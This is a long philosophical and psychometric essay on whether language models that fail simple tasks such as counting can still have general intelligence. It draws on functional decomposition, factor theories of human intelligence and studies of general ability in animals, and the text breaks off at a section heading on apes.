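# Whether a model can be credited with general intelligence or agency if it lacks the specific capacities beneath them

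## The argument from specific to general capacities

Intelligence and agency are general capacities, meaning abilities to succeed across many kinds of task and situation. In humans and other animals, they seem to rest on specific capacities for single kinds of task or operation, such as holding digits in mind, counting, planning a few moves ahead, or inhibiting a response. Psychologists and philosophers commonly explain general capacities in terms of specific ones. The question of whether a system could have a general capacity without the specific ones had little practical importance when animals were the only candidates.

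A person who can solve research-level mathematics problems can almost always also count to five and follow a simple rule. Language models do not follow this pattern. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, in December 2024, models solved about two per cent of them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached ninety per cent by the summer of 2026. Yet in January 2026, Sato's *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which can write code for fluid-dynamics simulations, failed to say whether the string 11000 contains an odd or even number of 1s. It also judged an 11-character string of brackets to be balanced, which is impossible for a string of odd length, and calculated 127 × 82 as 10,314 (it is 10,414).

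These scores and errors come from different models, and Sato tested GPT-5.2 without a calculator or other tools, so later models may well not repeat the mistakes. But GPT-5.2 is strange even on its own, because people who can program fluid dynamics know that two is even.

Some people conclude from such failures that the impressive performances do not show general intelligence at all. Written out, the reasoning has four steps:

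1. In humans and higher animals, specific capacities explain general ones.
2. In the same creatures, specific and general capacities are correlated.
3. General performance is therefore good evidence of a general capacity where the specific capacities are present.
4. Where the specific capacities are absent, one should doubt that the system has the general capacity, even if it performs well.

The argument has no single author. The classic statement of the claim about explanation is Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975). The correlation comes from the study of human test scores, where results on different ability tests all correlate positively across a population (the "positive manifold"). In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) make a weaker claim than the third step does, calling performance defeasible evidence at best. They also describe the critics who come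 closest to the fourth step. These critics cite the models' spectacular failures, along with their architecture and learning environment, as grounds for attributing their successes to memorisation and shallow pattern matching. Sato does not go that far. He draws a practical conclusion about trusting models with large financial transactions or a reactor, and he takes some of their errors as signs of reasoning.

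### Taking a capacity apart

One way to explain how a thing can do something is to bring the ability under a general law, as when Archimedes' principle explains why a cork rises in water. Cummins contrasted this with what he called the analytical strategy, which breaks the capacity into simpler capacities of the thing or its components and shows how their organised exercise amounts to the original capacity. By "organised" he meant arranged in a way that one could draw as a flow chart. An assembly line, for example, can produce a car because each station can do its own job and the jobs come in the right order. Cummins thought that psychology depends on this method, known as functional decomposition, more than any other science does. In *Analysis and Subsumption in the Behaviorism of Hull* he argued that capacities are the main thing psychology has to explain.

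In one of Cummins's examples, someone who knows nothing about cookery can bake a cake by following a recipe, because no single instruction needs special skill: add three eggs, stir, put the tin in the oven. The instruction "add three eggs" can be broken down further. The cook has to remember the number three, count the eggs as they go in, and stop at the third even though more are left in the box. This takes memory, counting and inhibition, none of which is specific to baking. For Cummins, a good analysis breaks a capacity down in this way. It explains more the simpler the parts are than the whole, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more the capacity depends on how they are organised.

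Dennett (1989), in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, applied the same picture to the mind. Describing a mind as a homunculus, a little man who does everything, explains nothing until he is replaced with a committee of "smaller, dumber homunculi", and each of those with a committee dumber still. Dennett had defended this hierarchy since the 1970s and still thought it had many virtues, but he had come to doubt that nature builds it from the top down, with the higher-level roles settled before the lower ones. He thought natural selection and learning instead put whatever parts happen to be available to some use that seems worthwhile.

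"Specific capacity" can mean something the whole system can do or one of the system's components, and the two are easily confused. Counting, for example, is something a cook does rather than a part of the cook. *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology* accordingly separates the question of which other capacities give a system a particular capacity from the question of what the system is composed of. Most tests of specific capacities, on people or on models, provide direct evidence about what the whole can do. Drawing conclusions about a model's internal parts from a failed parity test requires a further inference.

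### Parts that keep mostly to themselves

Decomposition works best when the parts interact only weakly. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the standard account of this, called near-decomposability. It describes a perfectly insulated building with good but imperfect walls between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach the same temperature after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only in aggregate, through something like their average temperature. If memory and counting were related like two of these rooms, one could study either without knowing much about the other.

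Simon also had an argument for why nature should be full of such systems. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of a thousand parts. Each time they add a part, they have a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted, which makes any unfinished assembly fall apart. Tempus builds the watch in one go and completes 0.99^1000 of his attempts, about 44 in a million. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and completes 0.99^10 of hers, about nine in ten. She needs 111 assemblies for each watch but loses only a twentieth as much work at each interruption, and overall Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long. Simon did not take the figure seriously as biology. He concluded that hierarchies are the complex forms that have had time to evolve. This gives reasonable support to the first step of the argument as it applies to animals. It extends to a trained network only if training also works by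 building up stable units, which we cannot assume, though Simon did think that human problem solving works in much this way.

Not every system divides neatly into parts with separate functions. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Richardson treated decomposition, and the assignment of each function to a particular structure, as heuristics that have served the life sciences well but sometimes mislead. Feedback is one reason they can mislead. Researchers often begin with a simple chain of parts and then find that later parts act back on earlier ones. In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel calls the result an "integrated system", whose components are independent only to a first approximation. *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* makes the stronger claim that both heuristics often fail in complex biological systems.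 *Getting over Atomism* takes one of the intermediate positions, keeping the parts but allowing what each one does to vary with context.

Dennett gave the example of an artificial network in which an investigator finds a node that is always on when the subject is dogs, and is tempted to call it the dog symbol. If the investigator disables that node, the network still tells dogs from cats almost as well as before, but it stops working when the nodes that seemed to be noise are disabled. Such a network is organised, but its parts don't match the names we give them. Our examples may also be unrepresentative. According to a reader's notes on *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon himself cautioned that complex systems without a hierarchy may largely escape our observation and understanding. We may think that minds decompose partly because the ones that do are the ones we can understand.

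### Correlated abilities and working parts

The first two steps of the argument describe different hierarchies, each with something general at the top. A factor hierarchy is a statistical ordering of abilities, from narrow to general, that researchers derive from how test scores correlate across a population. A functional decomposition describes how one system works. Neither implies the other. Nobody can run without a heart, but having one correlates with nothing among runners, because they all have one. Powerful engines and good brakes may be correlated across cars because expensive cars have both, but the engine is not part of how a car stops. So a correlation between counting and general intelligence across people would not show that anyone's intelligence works by counting.

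Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin made a stronger claim than correlation, holding that certain capacities come together as a matter of natural law. On their view, no organism can think that the girl loves John without being able to think that John loves the girl. Dennett, who quotes them, called their assumptions "pretty obviously false". He pointed out that we would readily say some animals think a lion wants to eat them, but we have no reason to suppose that they could think of wanting to eat the lion. He thought that this pairing of capacities was mostly a product of language. If he is right, the way abilities cluster in humans is a poor guide even to other animals.

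### How much a missing capacity should count

The fourth step does not follow from the other three. Performance is good evidence when the specific capacities are present, but it could still be good evidence when they are absent. There are two ways to fill this gap, and they lead to quite different arguments.

On the evidential reading, a missing specific capacity is evidence against the general one, and other evidence can outweigh it. Bayes's theorem shows what this evidence is worth. Suppose that a system's performance has already persuaded us, at odds of nine to one, that it is generally intelligent, and that we then find it cannot count. The new odds are

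new odds = old odds × P(cannot count | intelligent) / P(cannot count | not intelligent),

where both probabilities concern systems that perform this well. Put in some invented numbers. If, as with people, only one intelligent system in a hundred cannot count, against one in two of the others, the odds become 9 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.18, which is a probability of about 15 per cent. If forty in a hundred intelligent machines cannot count, the odds are 9 × 0.4/0.5 = 7.2, or about 88 per cent, and the discovery has hardly mattered. For people we have a good idea of the first of these probabilities. For machines we do not, and estimating it would require knowing already which machines are intelligent. I suspect that much of the disagreement about the argument is disagreement about this number.

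On the constitutive reading, having the specific capacities is part of what it is to have the general capacity, so a system that lacks them lacks the general capacity, however well it performs otherwise. A weaker version of this claim is true almost by definition. If general intelligence is success across many kinds of task, and counting is one of them, then a system that cannot count is slightly less general. But to conclude that the system has no intelligence at all, one would have to show that counting is essential to the concept of intelligence, and correlations among humans cannot show that.

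### When a capacity is absent

On either reading, the argument requires that the model really lack a specific capacity, and a failed test does not establish that. Competence is the underlying ability, and performance is what a system does on a given occasion. Millière and Buckner point out that neither guarantees the other. A model without the ability may succeed because the test questions were in its training data, or because some superficial regularity happens to correlate with the right answers. A model may also have the ability and fail for an unrelated reason.

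The multiplication error comes from Sato's measurements of what he calls the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. GPT-5.2's horizon was 126, meaning it got every product of two numbers up to 126 right, nearly 16,000 of them, when told to answer with only the integer. It seems odd to say that such a model lacks the capacity to multiply. Sato also examined the errors of smaller models. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family gave 2 for 1 × 1, and it may lack the concept of multiplication. A much larger version gave 1,006 for 34 × 29, where the answer is 986. The last digit is right and the result is out by 20, which looks like a carrying slip by a system that has the rule. The bracket error is harder to excuse, since a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons in writing before it answers often made it too.

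Unfamiliar material raises a similar problem. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested leading models on programming problems in esoteric languages, which hardly anyone uses. They scored between 0 and 11.2 per cent, although models do well in Rust and other less common mainstream languages. *EsoLang-Bench* attributes the low scores to scarce training text and a lack of incentive in later training, but acknowledges that only a controlled experiment could establish the cause. If this explanation is right, the models can program but lack exposure to these languages. However, we expect general intelligence to include the ability to learn an unfamiliar notation without much exposure.

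It also matters whether the test is given to a model or an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a language model plus a harness, the software that calls tools, keeps track of state and runs the loop of actions. An agent may have a capacity that its model lacks. Sato notes, for example, that an agent with a calculator may have no upper limit on error-free multiplication.

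### Lacking an ability and lacking parts

People who doubt that language models are intelligent often conflate two objections. One is that a model lacks a particular human capacity, such as reliable counting. The other is that it has no organised parts and merely retrieves answers, like a lookup table. Either could be true without the other. A bat's inability to do long division does not show that its brain lacks organisation, and a big enough table of sums would pass every arithmetic test without calculating anything.

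Failed tests are evidence that a model lacks an ability, but finding out whether it has organised parts requires looking at how it produces its answers. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) argues that at least some of the models' behaviour goes beyond table look-up, because it depends on internal states that carry information about a feature and that the system uses in dealing with that feature. Millière and Buckner report experiments in which erasing information about grammatical number from a model's internal activity damaged its ability to match verbs to their subjects. This is good evidence of a working part, at least for grammar, but it doesn't show that the model can count.

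### Other ways to build the same capacity

The main objection to the argument is that the hierarchy of capacities in humans and animals may be only one way to build a general capacity. It is modeled on Cummins's point about hearts. Surgeons have kept vertebrates alive with artificial pumps, so from the fact that blood circulates one can deduce at most that something is circulating it. Cummins considered the reply that a heart is necessary in normal circumstances, meaning in vertebrates at the present stage of evolution that no surgeon has altered. A similar restriction would not help here, because an argument limited to evolved, unaltered minds would not cover machines.

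Cummins did not reject reasoning from a performance to the parts behind it. We rightly infer nerve tissue from an animal's coordinated movement, because nerve tissue is part of our best explanation of such movement. Such an inference holds until someone finds a rival explanation. A defender of the argument can therefore say that missing specific capacities are a reason to doubt a model's general intelligence or agency until someone shows how general performance could arise without them.

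The pump example is also not enough to support the objection. The pump replaces the heart but still pumps, so the specific capacity remains. Similarly, a machine might store digits in a way quite unlike human memory, and a defender of the argument could accept this because the machine would still have the specific capacity to hold them. The objection becomes serious only if a system can have the general capacity while nothing in it does the specific job.

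## Human test scores and the correlation between abilities

The second step of the argument, that specific and general capacities are correlated, rests on more than a century of test scores. Children who do well in French tend to do well in mathematics, and people who can repeat a long string of digits tend to have large vocabularies. Hardly anyone disputes this pattern, called the positive manifold, but psychologists disagree about what causes it. The cause affects how strongly the correlation supports the first step, that specific capacities explain general ones.

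### Twenty-two schoolboys

*"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), by the British psychologist Charles Spearman, gave the first systematic account of the correlation between abilities, based on small groups of schoolchildren. At a village school, Spearman measured how finely the 24 oldest children could tell apart pitches, shades and weights, and compared the results with rankings of their cleverness in school and their common sense outside it. At a preparatory school, he had the examination rankings of 33 boys. His main table covers the 22 who took music lessons, because musical practice sharpens the ear and he wanted to compare boys with similar amounts of it.

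| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and they fall fairly steadily from left to right and from top to bottom. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy. One would expect it if every subject drew on a single common function to a different degree. Classics, which draws on it most, would then correlate more strongly with the other subjects than mathematics does.

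Spearman also thought that true correlations were higher than observed ones, because measurement errors hide part of any relationship. He tested his correction for this at a shooting range. A man and a woman fired at the same series of numbered bands, and the numbers they hit correlated at 0.52. The man's results correlated at 0.74 with his own from another round, and the woman's at 0.36 with hers. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives almost exactly 1, which is correct because they had aimed at the same bands. For the village children, the same correction put the correlation between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination at 1.01. No correlation can exceed 1, so the figure also suggests how rough the correction is with 24 children.

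Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". Much of the later dispute is about whether they share a single function or a group of them.

Spearman estimated that the common function accounted for 89 per cent of the differences between boys in telling two tones apart, and 74 per cent of those in mathematics. By that estimate, a few minutes of testing with a one-stringed instrument would measure general intelligence about as well as a boy's rank in arithmetic. But people don't translate Latin by telling tones apart, and an electronic tuner, which has no general intelligence, distinguishes tones better than any schoolboy. A specific capacity can therefore be an excellent sign of general intelligence in one population without being part of it.

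The correlations also allow for exceptions. Spearman noted that the best musician at the preparatory school was far from standing high intellectually. He explained that a correlation is only a tendency, and that we can judge from its size how often to expect exceptions.

### Three layers of ability

Even in Spearman's own data, one common function did not account for everything the tests had in common. Latin translation and Latin grammar shared something that French prose and French dictation lacked. He estimated that this extra element made up 26 per cent of what each pair had in common. Abilities evidently cluster, and an account with only a general factor and a separate remainder for each test leaves out the clusters.

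John Carroll's *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) is the standard map of them. Carroll reanalysed more than 460 datasets of test scores, school marks and ratings of competence, using factor analysis. This method looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations among many scores. The factors usually correlate with each other too, so one can apply the method again to them. Carroll ended up with three layers, or strata:

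- The lowest stratum contains narrow abilities, such as memory span, the number of items a person can repeat back after one hearing.
- The middle stratum contains eight broad abilities, among them reasoning about unfamiliar problems ("fluid intelligence"), acquired knowledge ("crystallised intelligence"), visual perception, and general memory and learning.
- At the top is a single general factor, usually written *g*, which accounts for the correlations among the broad abilities.

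Psychologists later merged this scheme with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow. But Carroll considered the evidence for a general factor overwhelming, while Horn argued throughout his career that no such factor exists.

The general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in a broad set of tests. In *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations* (2019), Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham analysed 97 samples from countries where psychologists had done much less testing. They found a single general factor in 94 of them, sometimes only after a second round of factor analysis, and the first factor accounted for 46 per cent of the variance on average. The pattern is therefore not limited to European schools, but more than half of the variance still comes from broad abilities,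 narrow abilities and chance.

The three strata are still a factor hierarchy and not a functional decomposition, and quite different machinery can produce the same correlations.

### Two models with the same correlations

Suppose first that Spearman was right and one general cause, *g*, contributes to every test. Put *g* and all the scores on a scale with a mean of zero and a variance of one. A person's score on test *i* is

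X_i = λ_i g + e_i

where the loading λ_i is the strength of the test's dependence on *g*, and e_i is everything peculiar to that test, including luck. The e terms have nothing to do with *g* or with each other. On this scale the correlation between two tests is the average, across people, of the product of their scores. Every term in the product that contains an e averages out to zero, and the average of g² is one, which leaves

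r_ij = λ_i λ_j.

Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 therefore have correlations with one another of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The general cause accounts for the square of each test's loading as a share of its variance, which is 64, 49 and 36 per cent. The average is about half, slightly more than in most real sets of tests.

Now suppose that there is no general cause. The mind contains 10,000 small elements instead, all of which vary from person to person by the same amount and independently of each other. The first test draws at random on 64 per cent of them, the second on 49 per cent and the third on 36 per cent, and a person's score is the sum of the elements the test draws on. The first two tests use 6,400 and 4,900 elements, and we should expect them to have 0.64 × 0.49 × 10,000 = 3,136 in common. Only these shared elements make the two scores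 vary together, so the expected correlation is

3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56.

For any large number of elements N, and tests that draw on shares p_i and p_j of them, the calculation is

r_ij = p_i p_j N / √(p_i N × p_j N) = √(p_i p_j).

The other two correlations are then √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 and √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42, exactly as before.

Three correlations are weak evidence for a single general cause, because one can usually find three loadings that fit them. With four tests, a single general cause implies that r_13 × r_24 equals r_14 × r_23, since each product contains all four loadings once. Spearman treated this equation as a sign of a general factor. The model with 10,000 elements satisfies it too, because each product comes to √(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4). That model also needs few elements common to every test. If ten tests each draw on a random half of the elements, any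 two of them correlate at 0.5, but only about ten of the 10,000 elements contribute to all ten tests.

Godfrey Thomson developed the second model. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) used dice to imitate a class of 36 boys taking ten tests. He and his students threw 145 dice for each boy, and each test's score was the sum of a particular set of them. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none towards more than five. The scores nevertheless met Spearman's criterion for a general factor. Thomson had chosen the arrangement of dice carefully and conceded that it was not random, but his later version used random draws and did not depend on such an arrangement. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, because his dice showed only that the correlations could not show whether it existed.

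Test scores still cannot distinguish Thomson's model from one with a general factor. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, revived his model under the name he had given to its elements. A later paper on it, *Measuring mental capacity*, describes the two models as "statistically indistinguishable" but radically different as accounts of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) points out that with one general factor, everyone's expected scores must lie along a single line in the space of possible scores, while Thomson's model appears to have no such restriction. This difference might allow a test, but nobody seems to have carried one out, and noise in real scores would blur the line.

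Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson divided general ability into pieces rather than eliminating it. On this argument, each bond is itself a small general ability because it can add to the score on any test, and the share of bonds that a test draws on equals its squared loading on the general factor. The algebra supports this. But a brain with one large cause of test performance would be very different from a brain with thousands of small, unrelated causes, whatever the mathematical similarities.

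Another of Tredoux's objections matters more for the argument about machines. Hard problems take several steps, some of which depend on the results of others, and something has to arrange them. Thomson's model only adds bonds together, so in Cummins's terms it has components but no organisation. Even if the model is true, it does not explain how anyone solves a problem. Neither does Spearman's, which has a single quantity and no steps.

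### Abilities that help each other grow

In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed a third account, that abilities correlate because each helps the others develop during childhood. They called this mutualism. For instance, a large vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading teaches new words. They took their equations from ecology, where the same mathematics describes species that benefit from each other's presence.

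The simplest case has two abilities. Each would grow to some limit of its own, K_1 or K_2, if left alone, and these limits are unrelated across people. Each ability also receives a boost of *m* times the level of the other. Growth then stops at

x_1 = K_1 + m x_2 and x_2 = K_2 + m x_1.

Solving the pair of equations shows that x_1 is proportional to K_1 + m K_2, and x_2 to K_2 + m K_1, so each adult ability depends on both limits. If the limits vary equally, the correlation between the abilities is 2m/(1 + m²), which is 0.55 when *m* is 0.3. Someone who tested only the adults would find a positive correlation and might well attribute it to a common cause that didn't exist.

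Mutualism predicts how abilities change over time, so psychologists can test it by measuring the same people more than once. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning* (2017), Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested several hundred people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A model with these mutual effects fit the data better than one in which a general factor drove both. This is fairly good evidence for mutualism, but the study was observational, so a third influence such as better schooling could produce some of the same pattern.

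Some evidence also counts against mutualism, the theory that abilities start out unrelated and gradually strengthen each other. If the theory is right, the general factor should be weaker in small children than in adults, but Gilles Gignac's *Dynamic Mutualism versus g Factor Theory* (2014) found a general factor of much the same strength from early childhood to old age. A defender of mutualism can reply that abilities mostly influence each other before children are old enough to test, which may be true but makes the theory harder to check. A gain in one ability should also spread to others, but early reports that practice on working-memory tasks (holding information in mind while using it) raised fluid intelligence did not hold up under later scrutiny. The training results could still fit mutualism if practice improves only the trained task and not the ability, or if gains take years to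 spread.

### Tests that share a bottleneck

In *Process Overlap Theory* (2016), Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway returned to Thomson's idea of overlap but specified what the overlapping elements do. They proposed that every test item requires several mental processes. Some are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others are executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention and hold back a wrong response, and many tests require these whatever the material.

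Kovacs and Conway also assume that strength in one kind of process cannot make up for weakness in another. Suppose someone can handle the verbal side of a word puzzle and the spatial side of a shape puzzle 90 per cent of the time, but keeps track of a puzzle's goal only 30 per cent of the time. If solving a puzzle requires both the relevant skill and keeping track of the goal, this person will solve about 27 per cent of either kind (0.9 × 0.3). Someone with the same verbal and spatial skills who keeps track 90 per cent of the time will solve 81 per cent. A difference in one process therefore produces a difference on both tests. Across many people, such differences make test scores correlate, and factor analysis extracts a general factor from those correlations. Kovacs and Conway regard that factor as an index of many processes, not as a process in anyone's head.

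Of these accounts, process overlap theory comes closest to supporting the argument. It explains broad success by specific capacities, including two from Cummins's cake example, memory and inhibition. It implies that if these capacities were very weak, a person would do badly at almost everything.

The evidence that a specific capacity underlies human intelligence is good for working memory but weak for inhibition. Kane, Hambrick and Conway reanalysed fourteen datasets in 2005 and found a typical correlation of 0.72 between working memory and fluid reasoning, after allowing for measurement error. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) compared fluid intelligence with performance on tasks that required people to inhibit a response, switch between rules or clear old items from memory. The correlations were between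 roughly zero and 0.2 once general speed was separated out. These tasks may measure executive processes badly, since scores on them tend to be noisy. But until someone measures those processes better, the claim that inhibition underlies human intelligence in general has less support than its place in textbooks suggests.

### Which way the explanation runs

In Spearman's and Carroll's models, general intelligence, or *g*, partly explains differences in specific abilities. People differ in French, for example, partly because they differ in *g*. The first step of the argument requires the reverse, that people have general intelligence because they have specific capacities such as memory and counting. The correlation between abilities, as usually interpreted, therefore supports the second step and contradicts the first.

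Carroll thought that the factors probably reflect physiology, such as the rate at which nerves fire. If that is true of *g*, then the general part of intelligence underlies the specific capacities, as the quality of the steel underlies the working of every part of an engine. A missing capacity would then be a sign of poor underlying physiology, but only in beings that have that kind of physiology.

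Someone who wants to keep the first step could adopt mutualism or process overlap instead. On these accounts, specific abilities or processes produce the correlations, and the general factor merely summarises them. But then the abilities or processes do not produce a general capacity with effects of its own. Tredoux recounts that Thomson compared factors to a cost-of-living index. The price of bread helps determine the index, but a rise in the index does not make bread more expensive. If general intelligence is like this, we return to the weaker constitutive reading, and a system that cannot count merely has a lower index.

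One could also reply that the argument uses "general intelligence" to mean an ability to succeed across many kinds of task, whereas *g* is a measure of how people differ. If everyone had identical abilities, there would be no *g* to find, but everyone would still be intelligent. This reply seems right, and it saves the argument from contradiction. It also means that a century of factor analysis provides hardly any evidence about what general intelligence, in the argument's sense, consists of.

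### Comparing people and studying one person

Even if we knew which abilities went together and why, the finding would still describe differences between people, and a pattern across people need not hold within any one of them. The psychologist Ellen Hamaker gives the example of typing. People who type fast make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice, but any one of them makes more mistakes when trying to type faster.

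Peter Molenaar described the general problem in *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science* (2004). Differences between people have the same structure as variation within a person only if everyone follows the same process and that process stays the same over time. Children who are learning to read change as they learn, and they probably don't all learn in the same way. Denny Borsboom and colleagues similarly concluded in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that even if a factor explains why one person scores higher than another, it may not operate inside either person to produce the answers.

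For *Within-person Structures of Daily Cognitive Performance Differ from Between-person Structures of Cognitive Abilities* (2020), Florian Schmiedek and colleagues had 101 young adults do nine cognitive tasks on a hundred separate days. The general factor was much less prominent in how one person's performance varied from day to day than in the differences between people, and the daily pattern differed a good deal from person to person. In both analyses, working memory accounted for the largest share of what the tasks had in common, which gives some support to process overlap theory.

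Variation from day to day does not reveal a mind's components either. If memory and reasoning both suffer after a bad night, the cause may be tiredness, and reasoning may not use memory. Researchers can find out only by disrupting memory and seeing what happens to reasoning, or by studying people whose memory has already failed. Studies of this kind have mostly come from a different part of psychology. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) traces the separation to a division that Lee Cronbach described in 1957, between research on the mechanisms people share and research on how people differ. The first two steps of the argument take one claim from each side and are easy to mistake for a single finding.

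### One very low score among ten high ones

The correlations do help show how much a missing capacity should count. Suppose that eleven tests each have a loading of 0.7 on a general factor, *g*, and that scores are normally distributed. Someone scores two standard deviations above average on the first ten tests, so the best estimate of their *g* is about 2.6 standard deviations above average. They then score two standard deviations below average on the eleventh. The estimate falls to about 2.1, which is still in the top two per cent of the population. If the factor model applies, one very poor result therefore offsets only a small part of the evidence from ten excellent ones.

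But the same model also predicts the eleventh score from the first ten. The prediction is about 1.8 above average, with a standard deviation of 0.75, so the actual score is five standard deviations away from it. Fewer than one person in a million should score that far from the prediction. Anyone who saw such a profile would suspect a misprint or a brain injury well before revising their estimate of *g*. The sensible conclusion is that this person does not belong to the population from which the loadings came.

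A system that does research mathematics but miscounts a short string is strange by the standard of human correlations between abilities. But we can't use those correlations to judge whether it is intelligent, because its strangeness is evidence that they don't apply to it. We would need correlations from a population the system belongs to. Researchers have looked for general factors in other animals and, more recently, across language models, but the correlations have to be measured separately in each population.

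### What remains of the first two steps

The second step holds as a claim about human populations. Specific abilities correlate with each other and with any broad average of them, and without other information about a person, a very low score on one is a good reason to expect low scores on others. The data don't establish that this is true of minds in general.

The first step has much less support. Psychologists have a well-tested list of the ways people differ, and several rival explanations of why those differences are correlated, but the list doesn't explain how anyone thinks. Working memory is the strongest candidate for a specific capacity that much of human intelligence depends on, and even there the evidence from test scores is indirect. Finding out whether people need working memory, or any other particular ability, requires looking at what they can still do without it.

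## General ability in mice, chimpanzees and other animals

The first two steps of the argument are claims about humans and higher animals. If they were true only of humans, we could hardly infer from that one species what other kinds of mind need. Comparative psychologists, who study learning and thinking across species, have looked for general ability in animals. They give many individuals the same practical problems and see whether those that do well on one also do well on the rest.

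### Five tasks for mice

The best-known result comes from Matzel, Han and colleagues (2003), in *Individual Differences in the Expression of a “General” Learning Ability in Mice*. They tested 56 mice on five learning tasks: fearing a signal paired with a shock, holding back from a movement with an unpleasant result, finding their way by tracking their own movements, telling odours apart, and navigating a space. The tasks called for different senses and movements, so a mouse with a keen sense of smell would have little advantage in most of them. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* explains that the group used a genetically mixed stock because many laboratory mice are almost genetically identical, which leaves few differences to correlate.

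Performance on all five tasks correlated positively, and one factor explained 38 per cent of the differences between the mice. Matzel's group called this factor general learning ability and has found it repeatedly. For *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex*, it split 60 mice into two sets of 30, and one factor explained 41 to 42 per cent of the variation in each. But when Charles Locurto and colleagues gave mice a similar set of tasks in 2003, mice that did well on some tasks tended to do worse on others, and the researchers found three factors. In *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (2023), a wild mouse's performance on one task hardly predicted its performance on another.

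A figure of 38 per cent looks close to the 40 to 50 per cent that is usual in humans, but the comparison is misleading because the percentage depends on how many tasks there are. Suppose that *n* tasks all correlate with each other at *r*, and that scores on each have a variance of one, so the total variance is *n*. The combination of scores that captures the most variance is then their sum, which after rescaling has a variance of 1 + (n − 1)r. Its share of the total is

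share = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

Even if five tasks are unrelated, the first component accounts for 20 per cent of the variance, and chance will push that share higher in a small sample. A share of 38 per cent from five tasks requires an average correlation of only (5 × 0.38 − 1)/4, or about 0.23, whereas a share of 46 per cent from ten human tests would require 0.4. General ability in these mice therefore seems much weaker than the percentages suggest.

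### An average correlation of 0.185

Poirier and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive tasks in animals. The average correlation was 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. At that average, performance on one task accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in performance on another. Poirier and colleagues considered this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

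By the formula above, five tasks that all correlated at 0.185 would still produce a leading factor that explains 35 per cent of the variance. A researcher could present the same data as evidence for general intelligence by reporting only the factor, or as evidence against it by reporting only the correlations. In the striped-mouse study, a factor counts as general if every task contributes positively to it and it explains more than 30 per cent of the variance. Five tasks can meet the 30 per cent threshold with an average correlation of 0.125, but ten tasks need 0.22.

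The choice of tasks matters as well as their number. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* reports on 31 pheasants that did nine tasks. The researchers analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks. They found a significant single factor in 14 of the sets, typically explaining 28 to 35 per cent of the variation, and only one of the 84 met the usual assumptions of factor analysis. A laboratory that had run only one of those 14 sets could have reported a general factor in pheasants. In dogs, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) reports a common factor with two narrower ones beneath it, rather like Carroll's strata for humans. The common factor explained 30 per cent of the variance after the researchers left out two measures that did not fit it.

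However, animal tests are noisy, and noise lowers the correlations between them. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues measured this noise in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (2023) by giving 43 great apes the same tasks every two weeks for a year and a half. Most of the tasks had a reliability of about 0.75 or better, where 1 means no measurement error. A task in which the apes chose between five and seven pieces of food had a reliability of only 0.47, although the apes as a group did well on it every time. If animal tasks typically had a reliability of 0.5, Spearman's correction for measurement error would raise the average correlation from 0.185 to 0.37, which is close to human levels. Most animal studies don't measure reliability, so nobody knows how large the correction should be.

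### Chimpanzees and other apes

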